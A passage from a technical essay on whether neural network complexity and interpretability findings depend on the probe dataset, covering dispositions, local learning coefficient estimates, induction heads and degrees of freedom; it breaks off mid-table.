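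A single point on a network's map may not distinguish it from another network. For example, an identity network can have the same two hidden units as the |x| network but subtract the second unit's output instead of adding it. The two networks then give the same outputs on positive inputs. On the earlier mix of inputs, in which a fraction p is negative, the identity network's mean squared error as an estimate of |x| is 10p and the |x| network's is zero, so their error maps agree only at p = 0. But their hidden activations are the same on every input, so even a complete map of the activations' dimension across probe datasets would not distinguish the two networks.

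### Dry sugar

A lump of sugar is soluble even when it is dry, although solubility is about what happens in water. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes Rudolf Carnap's early attempt to define them by observation, with the rule that if a thing is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule doesn't determine whether sugar that never gets wet is soluble. Carnap accepted this gap, but many philosophers considered it a serious problem, and later accounts mostly refer to what would happen if the sugar were put into water.

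No one in the dispute about networks needs to take a position as strong as Carnap's. Once someone has specified a distribution of legal documents, a network's LLC on it has a value whether or not anyone estimates it. The same is true for every other distribution on which the measure is defined, and together these values make up the map.

David Lewis held that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Likewise, two copies of a network have the same map even if one has only processed poetry and the other only program code. Sydney Shoemaker's front-door key is a possible counterexample to Lewis, because it loses the disposition to open that door when someone changes the lock, although the key stays the same. One reply is that the key keeps its disposition to open locks of a certain type. Similarly, a network's error on "today's news" changes overnight even though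 the network doesn't, because the phrase refers to a different distribution each day. The map avoids this problem because it assigns values to distributions, not phrases.

We can ask whether a map with infinitely many values is one property or a long list. *Multi-track dispositions* (Vetter, 2013) shows that ordinary dispositions raise the same question. Suppose one vase breaks if struck with a force of at least 5 newtons and a more delicate one breaks at 1 newton. Both are fragile, but "it would break if struck" is false of the sturdier vase, which survives a tap of 2 newtons. "It would break if struck with at least 5 newtons" is true of both, but it doesn't cover the delicate vase breaking at 2 newtons. No single conditional covers every fragile object and every breakage that shows its fragility, so a full description of fragility in conditionals needs infinitely many of them.

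Vetter concludes that the general disposition is more basic than its instances. Her best example is electric charge. Coulomb's law gives the force between two charges at any distance, and if the individual forces were more basic than the law, it would be puzzling that they all fit one formula. Similarly, in the |x| network, one formula, 2.5p, gives the error from deleting the second unit at every value of p.

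A published reply, *Vetter on Multi-Track Dispositions*, objects that Vetter doesn't say when two apparently unrelated dispositions count as parts of one. This is a difficulty for language models, because responses to French poetry and to program code both appear on a model's map, and so far no formula connects them. Some philosophers of mind, however, treat a varied collection of dispositions as one state. On the dispositionalist theory of belief, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers for language agents, to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances.

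### Findings that survive a change of data

A stronger version of the view counts a finding as a property of the network itself if it stays the same when the probe dataset changes. This resembles Robert Nozick's account of objectivity, which defines an objective fact as one that is invariant under all admissible transformations. The New York Review of Books illustrated the account with temperature in its review of Nozick's book *Invariances*. The numbers differ between centigrade and Fahrenheit, but some relationships between them do not. The step from 20 to 40 degrees centigrade is twice as large as the step from 10 to 20, and the same is true in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 104. The ratio between two temperatures does depend on the scale, since 40 is twice 20 but 104 is not twice 68.

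In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) applies Nozick's criterion to machine learning and argues that invariance is a better guide to truth than probability. In one of his examples, X₁ causes Y, which causes X₂. The amount of noise in X₁ and Y, e, differs between settings. Predicting Y from its cause, X₁, alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every setting. Predicting Y from its effect, X₂, alone gives a coefficient that changes with the noise: e²/(e² + ½), which is 0.67 when e is 1 and 0.95 when e is 3.

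This is encouraging for the stronger version, but the example was built so that the link from X₁ to Y never changes. Training methods based on the same principle have had a mixed record, and Lopez-Paz acknowledges that there was limited evidence that they outperformed ordinary training. The coefficient for X₂ also follows a fixed formula in e, so someone who holds only the weaker version would keep it as part of the map.

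A statement by the physicist Eugene Wigner, quoted in Roberts (2013), fits the weaker version better. Wigner wrote that if events A and B always lead to X, and a symmetry such as a rotation turns A and B into A′ and B′, then A′ and B′ always lead to X′, which is X transformed in the same way. The symmetry preserves the connection between the events even though it changes the events themselves. Similarly, the connection between a probe distribution and a network's result can stay fixed while every measured number changes.

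### Which changes?

When half the negative inputs are −1 and half are −2, the error from deleting the |x| network's second unit, divided by p, is 2.5 for any p above zero. If the negative inputs are all −1, the result is 1, and if they are all −2, it is 4. The result therefore depends on which negative numbers the inputs include, but not on how many inputs are negative. The philosopher James Woodward, whom Lopez-Paz quotes, makes the general point that calling a relation invariant is incomplete without saying under which changes.

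Choosing the range of datasets is hard. If it is too narrow, almost every finding holds. If it includes every possible dataset, even the finding that the second unit affects the output fails, because the unit does nothing on positive numbers. Lopez-Paz similarly warns that what a language model's answers have in common across contexts may be vacuous if there are too many contexts. He also cites Federica Russo, who found no "golden recipe" for choosing environments in the social sciences. Nozick thought that scientists can't know the admissible transformations in advance, but discover them step by step, along with the facts. That may be true of networks too, in which case a researcher can't use the criterion to settle a dispute about structure before doing much of the work.

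A finding can also hold across datasets for reasons unrelated to the network. Principal component analysis, for example, returns perpendicular directions on every dataset because the method requires it. *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention* (Debs and Redhead, 2007) discusses the corresponding problem in physics, where an invariant may reflect an earlier convention. A partial safeguard is to repeat the measurement on a network with random weights. If the finding appears there too, it probably reflects the method or the data rather than anything training produced.

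Measurements on ten collections of web text can also agree because the collections share the same gaps. Lopez-Paz makes this point about a single model's answers in different contexts, which are not independent sources and can't reveal an error present throughout the training corpus.

### The size of the map

When a measurement is an average over inputs, its values on single inputs determine the result for every probe distribution. For example, the mean error from deleting the second unit of the |x| network is an average of squared errors that equal x² on each negative input and zero on the rest. Elliott and Murfet take a similar approach to susceptibilities, since the response to a small shift towards any probe distribution is a weighted average of the responses to single data points. Their approach describes the map only near the distribution where they start.

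Other measurements can't be built up this way. The |x| network's activations span one dimension on 1, 2 and 3, and one on −1, −2 and −3, but two on all six numbers.

Gordon and colleagues used 13 parts of the Pile. For an average, one measurement on each part is enough to calculate the result for any mixture of the parts. For a measurement that can't be calculated this way, someone who varies the proportions in steps of ten percentage points has 646,646 mixtures to try, and these still leave out any text that is not in the 13 parts.

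A network can have a complete map even if nobody can measure all of it, just as sugar is soluble even though nobody can test every lump. Chemists don't need to test every lump because they have a theory that predicts the untested cases. The formula 2.5p predicts the untested cases for the |x| network, and we got it by reading the weights. For a large language model, a researcher has only scattered points and must guess how the map behaves between them.

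### Mechanisms that few inputs reach

Random probe datasets usually miss rare inputs, such as those containing a password that appears in only one input in a million. A mechanism that detects the password will therefore show no effect on the output in nearly every such dataset, although it is real and may be the most important thing to know about the network.

Relaxing the criterion so that a finding only has to hold on a suitable proportion of datasets doesn't help much. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed a similar standard for dispositions, under which a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which it is struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is hard to say what a proportion means when there are infinitely many cases and some should count for more than others. Applying the standard to networks would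 require choosing how to weight datasets, and the criterion was supposed to remove that kind of choice. The password mechanism would still fail under most weightings.

A better repair is to include the condition in the finding, as in "when the input contains the password, this mechanism changes the output." That can hold across poetry, program code and medical abstracts, but someone must already have found the password. Any result also becomes invariant if its condition is narrow enough. "On this exact dataset, the error is 1.25" stays true whatever other datasets are tested. Philosophers have faced the same problem in trying to define fragility as breaking when struck under the right conditions, which is circular if the right conditions are just those in which the object breaks. Researchers must be able to check a useful condition without looking at the result, and it should cover inputs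 that nobody has tried.

Invariance can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a network has two identical units and outputs 1 if either is active. Deleting one unit does not change the output on any input, so the unit appears to have no effect whichever dataset is used. But it can still produce the output when the other unit is missing, just as a glass in protective packaging is still fragile although it would not break if struck. A researcher would discover this only by deleting both units.

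### What the other two views would accept

Elliott and Murfet define the map and treat it as well behaved, so holders of the data-relative view can accept the weaker version with little change. They would object to calling the map a property of the network alone, because in their theory it describes how structure depends on data. They could add that the map has gaps, because the theory behind the LLC assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the loss. Training brings the weights close to a minimum for the training distribution, but they may be far from one for another q.

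The stronger version would be of little use to them, because they learn what a component does from the examples it responds to differently. A quantity that did not change with the data would have a susceptibility of zero for every example. Nozick partly supports them, since he thought understanding something includes knowing which transformations change it.

Those who locate structure in the weights would agree that the weights fix the map, but would say that the map describes the effects of structure, not the structure itself. A doctor in a Molière play explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Saying that a network makes an error of 1.25 at a point because its map has that value there explains no more than the doctor does. Different mechanisms can also produce the same map, just as some objects are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and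 others because of weak bonds between molecules. In the |x| network, doubling the first unit's input weight and halving its output weight leaves every output unchanged, so the two versions cannot be told apart from a map of outputs.

Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition is separate from its physical basis. David Armstrong identified the two, while Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued that they are distinct, partly because one disposition can have several bases. On Armstrong's view, a network's map from inputs to outputs would be more closely related to its weights than it seems.

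Holders of the weight-based view could accept invariance across datasets as a test that a network's real parts should pass once the conditions are stated, but not as proof that a researcher has found those parts. For example, if every available dataset lies on the curve y = x², researchers will keep finding a dictionary that describes the curve, even when the layer under study only rotates the plane.

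## Does the local learning coefficient change with the data?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined only relative to a data distribution, but changing the distribution doesn't always change the LLC. If a network fits its data perfectly, its exact LLC is often the same on very different mixtures of the same inputs. However, researchers can usually only estimate the LLC, and the estimate may change a lot even when the exact value doesn't.

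### From volumes to estimates

Suppose a network's weights w* are at a local minimum of the loss L. Within a small region around w*, let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

sometimes with an extra factor that depends on the logarithm of ε. The exponent λ is the LLC. Halving a small ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so it takes about λ more bits to pick out the smaller region.

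*The Local Learning Coefficient* gives two examples with two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. This is half the number of weights, as for any regular model. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, the low-loss region is much larger, and λ is ¼.

Computing such volumes directly is impractical for a large network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They start at w*, make many small random moves, and record the loss along the way. The sampler aims to visit each setting w with probability proportional to

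exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

Here Lₙ is the average loss on n examples. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and the localisation strength γ keeps it close to w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w*)).

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) tested this estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices. The estimates agreed with the exact learning coefficients known from theory for networks of up to 100 million weights. However, Furman and Lau measured at exact minima of the loss, and nobody can confirm that a trained language model is at one.

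Wang and colleagues extended the LLC in two ways. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a distribution other than the training distribution. The weight-refined LLC varies the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest fixed. The two can be combined, for example to measure the complexity of one head with respect to program code.

### A rare input

A network with two weights shows how the exact value and the estimate come apart. Let its output be f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and let the correct output always be zero, so that the best weights are both zero. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, the mean square of x₁ is 1, and the mean square of x₂ is s. Half the mean squared error is then

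L = ½(w₁² + s·w₂²).

The probe distribution determines s. If x₂ is 1 or −1 on 1% of the inputs and 0 on the rest, s is 0.01.

When s is above zero, the weights with loss below ε fill an ellipse of area 2πε/√s. Halving ε halves this area, so λ is 1 however small s is. When s is zero, w₂ has no effect, and the low-loss region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. The exact LLC therefore stays at 1 as x₂ becomes rarer, and drops to ½ only when x₂ disappears from the data.

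The estimate falls gradually instead. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, the sampled weights have variance 1/(nβh + γ), and the average rise in loss is h/2 times that variance. Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh/(nβh + γ).

The curvatures in this example are 1 and s. With nβ = 1000 and γ = 10, the results are:

| s | Exact LLC | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
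| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | ½ | 0.50 |

At s = 0.0001, the estimate is practically the same whether x₂ is rare or absent. Raising nβ would help, but nβ would have to reach 900,000 for the second direction to contribute 90% of its exact value. With the standard choice β = 1/log n, that requires about 15 million examples.

A direction contributes half its exact value when its curvature equals γ/nβ, which is 0.01 here. Wang and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 200 for their language model, so the halfway point is a curvature of about 6.7. The largest curvature they saw during training was about 5,000, and a direction with that curvature would contribute almost its full value of 0.5. A direction with curvature 1 would contribute only 0.065. The formula is exact only where the loss is quadratic, but it shows roughly how much these settings undercount directions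 with low curvature.

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, make a similar point about models of text. They split a distribution of token sequences into patterns, called modes, and rank them by strength. Under certain assumptions about how sensitive the model is to weak modes, they prove that LLC estimates are unaffected by modes below some threshold. The estimate describes an "effective" distribution that lacks the weaker patterns, and the inverse temperature sets how fine a pattern can be and still affect the estimate. They think this also explains why estimates can be reliable at weights that are not strictly a minimum of the full loss.

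### Why the proportions often don't matter

The result for s above zero is a special case of a more general one. Let D(x, w) ≥ 0 measure how far the predictions of the network with weights w are from the true distribution of answers on input x. Suppose the network matches this distribution at w*, so that D(x, w*) is zero for every input. The excess loss K(w) is the average of D(x, w) over the input density q.

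Now replace q with another density q′ and keep the correct answers the same. Suppose there are positive constants c and C such that, for every input,

c·q(x) ≤ q′(x) ≤ C·q(x).

Since D is never negative, the new excess loss K′ satisfies

cK(w) ≤ K′(w) ≤ CK(w).

Any weights with K below ε/C therefore have K′ below ε, and any weights with K′ below ε have K below ε/c. In terms of volume,

V(ε/C) ≤ V′(ε) ≤ V(ε/c).

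The volumes on the left and right both shrink in proportion to ε^λ, so the one in the middle must too. The constants c and C change the size of the volume but not the exponent. The weights w* are still a minimum, because K′ is zero there.

Changing a mixture from 90% English and 10% code to 10% English and 90% code divides the density of English by nine and multiplies the density of code by nine. If a network predicted both English and code perfectly, its exact local learning coefficient would be the same on the two mixtures.

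The |x| network also behaves this way. Near its trained weights, each unit affects the output only through the product of its input and output weights. The first unit's product affects the output for positive inputs and the second's for negative inputs, and each contributes ½ to the LLC. The exact LLC is therefore 1 on any dataset with both signs, whether 0.1% or 50% of the inputs are negative, and ½ on a dataset with only one sign.

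Comparing volumes is a standard step in the mathematics of learning coefficients. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) lists as a known property that two sums of squares give the same exponent if each bounds the other up to a constant factor. Graziani applies this to a change of coordinates, but the argument works equally well for a change in the input density.

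*The Local Learning Coefficient* and Furman and Lau both stress that the exponent depends on the data. That is compatible with this result, because their "data" include the correct answers and the range of inputs as well as the proportions.

The constants can still be enormous. Doubling the density of some inputs can change the low-loss volume by a factor of up to 2^λ, which is about 10³⁰ if λ is 100. The exponent would eventually outweigh any constant with unlimited training data, but no real network has that. So two datasets can give the same exact LLC and still have very different low-loss volumes at any loss that matters in practice.

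### When the exact value does change

Removing a kind of input entirely can change the exact LLC, as it does at s = 0, where no positive c satisfies the condition. However, a smooth counterpart of ReLU typically gives a tiny output where ReLU gives zero, so removing the negative inputs would leave the second unit's weights with a very small curvature instead of none. That curvature would affect the exact LLC as much as a large one, but would barely change the estimate.

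Two distributions can also cover the same range and still fail the condition, if the density of one gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere. Consider a classifier that outputs 1 when x is above its single weight w and 0 otherwise, and suppose the correct threshold is zero. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, the classifier is wrong on a fraction |w|/2 of inputs, and λ is 1. If x instead has density |x| on the same interval, inputs near zero are rare, the fraction is w²/2, and λ is ½.

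Changing the correct answers can change λ even when the inputs stay the same. One of Graziani's examples is a network with one input and one hidden unit, which raises its input to a power. If the power is 2, the network's output is b·a²·x², where a and b are the weights. When the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to a⁴b², so λ is ¼, as in the earlier example. When the correct output is x², λ is ½. The best weights also differ between the two cases.

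The argument also requires a network that can fit the truth. Suppose a network ignores its input and always outputs w². The correct answer is −1 for one group of inputs and +1 for another, and a fraction p of the inputs are in the second group. The mean squared error is

1 + 2(1 − 2p)w² + w⁴.

At p = 0.4, w = 0 is the minimum and λ is ½. At p = 0.5, the w² term vanishes and λ is ¼. At p = 0.6, w = 0 is no longer a minimum, so the LLC there is undefined. Going from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the density of each group by a factor of only 1.5, and the correct answers stay the same. The proof fails here because an increase in error on one group can cancel a decrease on the other, which can't happen when every term is at least zero. Language models don't match the distribution of real text exactly, so this is the relevant case for them.

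Anyone who computes a data-refined LLC risks getting a wrong estimate, because the weights may not be at a minimum of the new loss and the estimator still returns a number when they aren't. Suppose the loss is ½(w − 0.05)² and the sampler starts at w = 0 with nβ = 1000 and γ = 10. The sampler drifts downhill, so the average loss falls below the starting loss and the estimate is about −0.75. The correct value at the true minimum is ½. A negative estimate is easy to recognize as an error, but if the minimum is at 0.02 instead, the estimate is about 0.3, which looks plausible.

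### Two induction heads

Wang and colleagues applied the refined LLCs to the 16 attention heads of a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights, which they had trained on text from the Pile. Two heads in the second layer, 1:6 and 1:7, are induction heads. If the current token occurred earlier in the text, they help the model predict the token that followed it before. Most of the other heads help with multigrams, common token sequences that the model has memorised.

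At the end of training, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly identical LLCs on the Pile, but on GitHub code the LLC of 1:6 was significantly higher. The researchers expected code to raise the LLCs of induction heads, because code often repeats variable names and syntax, and to lower the LLCs of heads whose multigrams are uncommon in code. The measurements agreed with both expectations.

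They took the gap between 1:6 and 1:7 to mean that 1:6 was more specialised in patterns common in code. They tested this by ablation, replacing a head's output with its average value and looking for the tokens whose predictions worsened most. These tokens tended to involve punctuation and special characters more for 1:6 than for 1:7. The LLC on code also peaked several thousand training steps later for 1:6, and ablating each head in turn gave further evidence that the two had developed at different times.

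Ablation could have revealed some of this without the LLC. The researchers compared three kinds, which replace a head's output with zero, its average, or the head's output on another input. The last kind ranked the heads at the end of training in almost the same order as the LLC did. But ablation was worse than the LLC at distinguishing head 1:6 from the multigram heads, and better at revealing that one first-layer head had behaved unusually for much of training.

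The induction heads' higher LLC estimates on code are hard to explain as changes in the exact LLC. Suppose the model predicted all of its text perfectly, and the Pile contained every kind of code in the GitHub sample. Weights with low loss on the Pile would then also have low loss on the code, up to a constant factor. As the loss threshold fell, the low-loss volume for code would shrink no faster than the one for the Pile, so a head's exact LLC could not be higher on code than on the Pile.

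One possible reason is the effect in the two-weight example. If x₂ is active on 1% of a large dataset and on every input in one part of it, the estimate rises from 0.75 on the whole to 0.99 on the part, though the exact LLC is 1 on both. Another possible reason is that the model is small and fits neither dataset perfectly. Either way, the result is good evidence that damaging head 1:6 harms predictions on code more than damaging head 1:7 does, but much weaker evidence that the heads have different exponents.

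In another test, the researchers kept the text but replaced the real next tokens with the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can learn simple multigrams but has no second layer to combine them. Early in training, the heads' LLCs with these targets were similar to their LLCs with the real next tokens. Later, they fell relative to those values, especially for the multigram heads in the first layer. This was surprising because ablation indicated that these heads were still mainly involved in predicting multigrams.

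The researchers guessed that the first-layer heads had stopped handling some simple multigrams and begun helping second-layer heads with harder ones, such as nested brackets. To check, they ablated the first-layer multigram heads only in the input to head 1:5, which matches brackets. This raised the loss on sentences with nested brackets, starting at the point in training where they had expected the heads' role to change. By the end of training, the ablation had little effect on non-nested brackets. These results make their interpretation more convincing than the LLCs alone would. The new targets change the labels, so even the exact LLC may differ, and the two-layer model's weights may not be near a minimum of the new loss.

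Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm the weights are at a minimum and that nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, so they trust the heads' ranking by estimated LLC more than the values. They also rely more on curves over all of training than on final numbers. When they trained three more models from different random starting weights, two of the four models ended up with only one induction head, so the split between two induction heads could appear in at most two of the runs.

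They also measured the LLC of the whole network on many other datasets, including scientific abstracts and text in several languages. Except for the program code curves, the curves over training mostly looked like the original shifted up or down. Among the abstracts, mathematics had the highest values, followed by computer science, physics and economics. Some features of the curves also appeared at slightly different times, but the researchers thought this had more to do with raising nβ from 23 to 30 than with the datasets.

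### Counting brackets or checking their order

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the data to change the LLC, then tested whether this affected what new networks learned. They began with small transformers from earlier work by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, which classify sequences of up to 40 brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data leave out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order.

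A network can therefore classify the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The omitted sequences show which method it uses, because a network that checks nesting rejects them and one that compares counts accepts them. Since a Bayesian learner prefers the simpler of two solutions with equal loss, Wang and Murfet reasoned that raising the LLC of one solution should make it less common.

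For each of 1,024 training sequences, they estimated a susceptibility, the rate at which the LLCs of nesting and counting networks would change if that sequence were given more weight. This led them to two kinds of near miss. "Almost nested" sequences are correct apart from two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" sequences have counts that differ by two, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones, as in "))((((". For each kind, they made a new dataset by removing some of the sequences labelled false and adding near misses. They then measured the LLCs of 15 of the existing networks on each dataset, and trained 100 new networks on each.

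| Dataset | LLC of existing networks, compared with the original data | Mean accuracy of new networks on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | — | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Much higher for nesting networks, about the same for counting networks | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | Lower for both, especially nesting networks | 0.497 |

High accuracy on the omitted sequences means that a network checks the nesting. All 100 networks trained on the "almost nested" dataset learned to count instead. The "almost equal" dataset made nesting more common, as intended. Wang and Murfet had designed it to do this by raising the LLC of counting networks, but it lowered the LLC of nesting networks instead. They suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for a method based on small changes.

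The gap between the two algorithms' estimated LLCs was different on each of the three datasets. Two networks that classify the same training data perfectly can therefore differ in measured complexity by an amount that depends on the probe dataset.

It is less clear whether the exact LLCs changed. Both kinds of near miss already occur in the original distribution, where about 500 of 100,000 random sequences are "almost nested" and 3,700 are "almost equal". The new datasets make them far more common but don't change the correct labels, so the densities differ by a bounded factor. If the networks fitted the labels exactly, their exact LLCs would be the same on all three distributions. Wang and Murfet's general statement that changing the data distribution changes the LLC at each minimum is too strong for this case.

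Real classifiers don't quite meet the condition, because they never give the correct label a probability of exactly 1. The sampler's settings could also account for the changes. Wang and Murfet used nβ = 100 and γ = 500, so a direction must have a curvature of 5 to count for half its exact value. "Almost nested" sequences rose from roughly 0.5% of the false examples to more than a third, which could raise the curvature of many directions above 5.

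I think the retraining results are still a reason to take the estimates seriously. The estimated gap moved in the right direction both times, and an LLC that was identical on all three datasets could not have predicted which algorithm would become more common. This evidence is indirect, because the new data also change every step of training and the LLC may not have caused the difference. The prediction also assumes that ordinary training favours the same solutions as a Bayesian learner, which Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis with some support.

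### Following the LLC through training

Researchers also track the LLC while the data stay fixed and the weights change, to try to see when a network acquires a new mechanism. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) did this for grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, and suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Their networks learned to add numbers modulo a prime. In their account, the memorising solution has a higher LLC than the general one, although both have almost no training loss. LLC estimates based only on the training data tracked the onset of generalisation.

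Cullen and colleagues also derived exact formulas for networks whose hidden units square their input. For a typical exact solution with K hidden units, provided K is not too large,

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

With p = 7 and K = 10, λ is 100. A regular model with the same 210 weights would have a λ of 105. The network's λ is lower because each hidden unit's input and output weights can be rescaled together without changing the output. The formula includes the network's size but not the input frequencies, which fits the argument about bounded factors.

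The local learning coefficient indicates which of two solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer, but when training moves from one to the other depends on the optimiser.

The LLC of a whole network can also fail to reveal a mechanism as it forms. In Wang and colleagues' original run, the LLC fell while previous-token heads developed. These heads attend to the preceding token and supply information to the induction heads. In some of the runs from other starting weights, the LLC did not fall at this stage, yet every run ended with at least one previous-token head and one induction head. A different probe dataset can make a stage easier to see. In the original run, the development of induction showed more clearly in the LLC when it was measured on GitHub code than on the Pile.

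## Degrees of freedom at training inputs and at new inputs

Degrees of freedom is an older measure of complexity than the LLC. It measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on its training labels, and is expressed as an effective number of free parameters, whereas the LLC describes the volume of low-loss weights. One fitted function can have different degrees of freedom at its training inputs and at new inputs.

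### Labels and fitted values

Suppose the n training inputs are fixed and each label yᵢ is a true value plus random noise with variance σ². A fitting procedure turns the labels into a function, whose prediction at the i-th training input is the fitted value ŷᵢ. Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, credit the formal definition to the statistician Bradley Efron:

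df = (1/σ²) × Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ).

The covariance measures how much ŷᵢ and yᵢ would vary together if we drew the noise many times and repeated the fit each time. If they move together, the procedure is following the noise in that label.

The simplest procedure predicts the average of all n labels at every input. Raising one label by 1 raises its own fitted value by 1/n, so the covariance between each label and its fitted value is σ²/n. These covariances sum to σ², which is one degree of freedom. Least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the total squared error, has p degrees of freedom when it uses p independent features (input variables) and p is at most n. Averaging the labels of the k nearest training inputs gives n/k degrees of freedom.

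Now take any procedure that always fits its training labels exactly. Each fitted value equals its label, so each covariance is the variance of the noise, σ², and

df = nσ²/σ² = n.

The calculation doesn't involve the function's behaviour between the training inputs, so a smooth curve through ten points and a wildly oscillating one both have 10 degrees of freedom.

That is the right answer for the original purpose of degrees of freedom, which statisticians developed to measure how far the training error understates the error on fresh labels at the same inputs. The expected gap is 2σ²df/n. A model that fits the training labels exactly has zero training error, and its expected squared error on fresh labels is 2σ², because the old and new labels each contribute noise with variance σ². The gap is therefore the same for all such models, however much their predictions differ at other inputs.

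### Ten points joined by straight lines

To score a model elsewhere, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, start from methods that predict a weighted sum of the training labels,

ŷ(x) = s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ.

If the smoothing weights sᵢ(x) don't depend on the labels, the method is a linear smoother. The variance of its prediction at x is σ² times the sum of the squared smoothing weights. Curth and colleagues define the effective number of parameters on a chosen set of inputs as

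n × the average of Σ sᵢ(x)² over those inputs.

At the training inputs, this agrees with Efron's count for least squares and for linear smoothers that fit exactly, though not for every smoother.

Suppose a procedure joins ten training points with straight lines and continues the last line beyond the final point. At a fraction t of the way from one training input to the next, the smoothing weights on their two labels are 1 − t and t, and the sum of the squared weights is (1 − t)² + t². This sum is 1 at a training input and ½ at a midpoint, where the prediction averages two noisy labels. The sum's average over a gap is ⅔.

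Luan and colleagues use a slightly different formula. For a linear smoother that fits the training data exactly, it gives n/2 plus half the count from Curth and colleagues.

| Where we score the function | Sum of squared smoothing weights | Curth and colleagues | Luan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Midpoints | ½ | 5 | 7.5 |
| Spread evenly between training inputs | ⅔ (average) | 6.7 | 8.3 |
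| One gap beyond the last point, equal spacing | 5 | 50 | 30 |

In the last row, the prediction is twice the final label minus the label before it, which amplifies the noise in both. The count can therefore exceed the number of training examples when the probe inputs lie outside the range of the training inputs.

The fitted function is the same in every row, but its degrees of freedom depend on where we score it. This favours the view that complexity is relative to a data distribution. However, the formula (1 − t)² + t² holds between training inputs whatever probe dataset we choose, and we can use it to calculate the degrees of freedom for any distribution over inputs in that range. This fits the intermediate view, in which the fixed property is the whole pattern of results.

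### Matching a model to least squares

These formulas require smoothing weights, which many models don't have in any simple form. In *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) avoid the weights by comparing a model with a least-squares reference model. They subtract the model's expected training error from its expected error on fresh inputs and labels, then find how many features the reference model would need to have the same gap.

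The reference model has d features drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the correct answer is a linear function of them. Its expected training error is σ²(1 − d/n), and its expected error on fresh inputs is σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)). The gap is

σ² × (d/n + d/(n − d − 1)).

With 100 examples, a model whose gap is about 1.5σ² has roughly 50 degrees of freedom. The reference gap becomes infinite at d = n − 1, so no model can have more than 99 degrees of freedom by this measure.

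This count has two versions. The "emergent" version uses the real labels, so it also rises if the model is systematically wrong about the true function. The "intrinsic" version uses the same training procedure on labels that are pure noise, which isolates the procedure's tendency to overfit.

Patil and colleagues fitted linear models to 100 examples, using between 1 and 300 features. The true function was partly nonlinear, and they repeated the simulation 500 times. They used ordinary least squares for up to 100 features. With more than 100, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the labels exactly, so they chose the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The classical count rose steadily to 100 and stayed there, while the intrinsic count fell as the number of features grew beyond 100. The model with the lowest prediction error had more than 100 features but a relatively low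 intrinsic count.

Their formulas give exact values for a simpler case, in which the features are Gaussian and uncorrelated:

| Features | Classical count | Intrinsic count at new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 110 | 100 | 91 |
| 150 | 100 | 69 |
| 300 | 100 | 50 |

The count falls because each label has less influence on predictions at new inputs. With more than 101 features, the expected sum of squared smoothing weights at a new input is n/(p − n − 1), where p is the number of features. The sum is about 11 with 110 features and 0.5 with 300. By this measure, a model with 300 coefficients is about as complex as an ordinary least-squares model with 50.

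However, part of the intrinsic count does not depend on predictions at new inputs. Even if the labels had no influence on those predictions, the count would still be about 38, because a training error of zero understates the error on new data by at least σ².

The choice of reference model also affects the numbers. For the ten joined points, the matching formula gives 5.3 at the training inputs, 4.6 at the midpoints and 4.9 for inputs spread evenly between them. All three measures rank these locations in the same order, but the size of the differences varies from measure to measure.

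### When the new inputs come from a different distribution

Patil and colleagues also estimate how much of a model's complexity is due to covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the relationship between inputs and labels the same. They calculate the model's degrees of freedom with real labels and with pure noise, in each case with and without the shift. The effect of the shift may differ between real labels and noise, so they average the two effects. This is a simple case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors.

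Take the model with 100 examples and 300 uncorrelated features again. Suppose the true function is linear and its variance is 1.5 times that of the noise, and let the shift double every new input. The formulas give these counts:

| Training labels | No shift | Inputs doubled |
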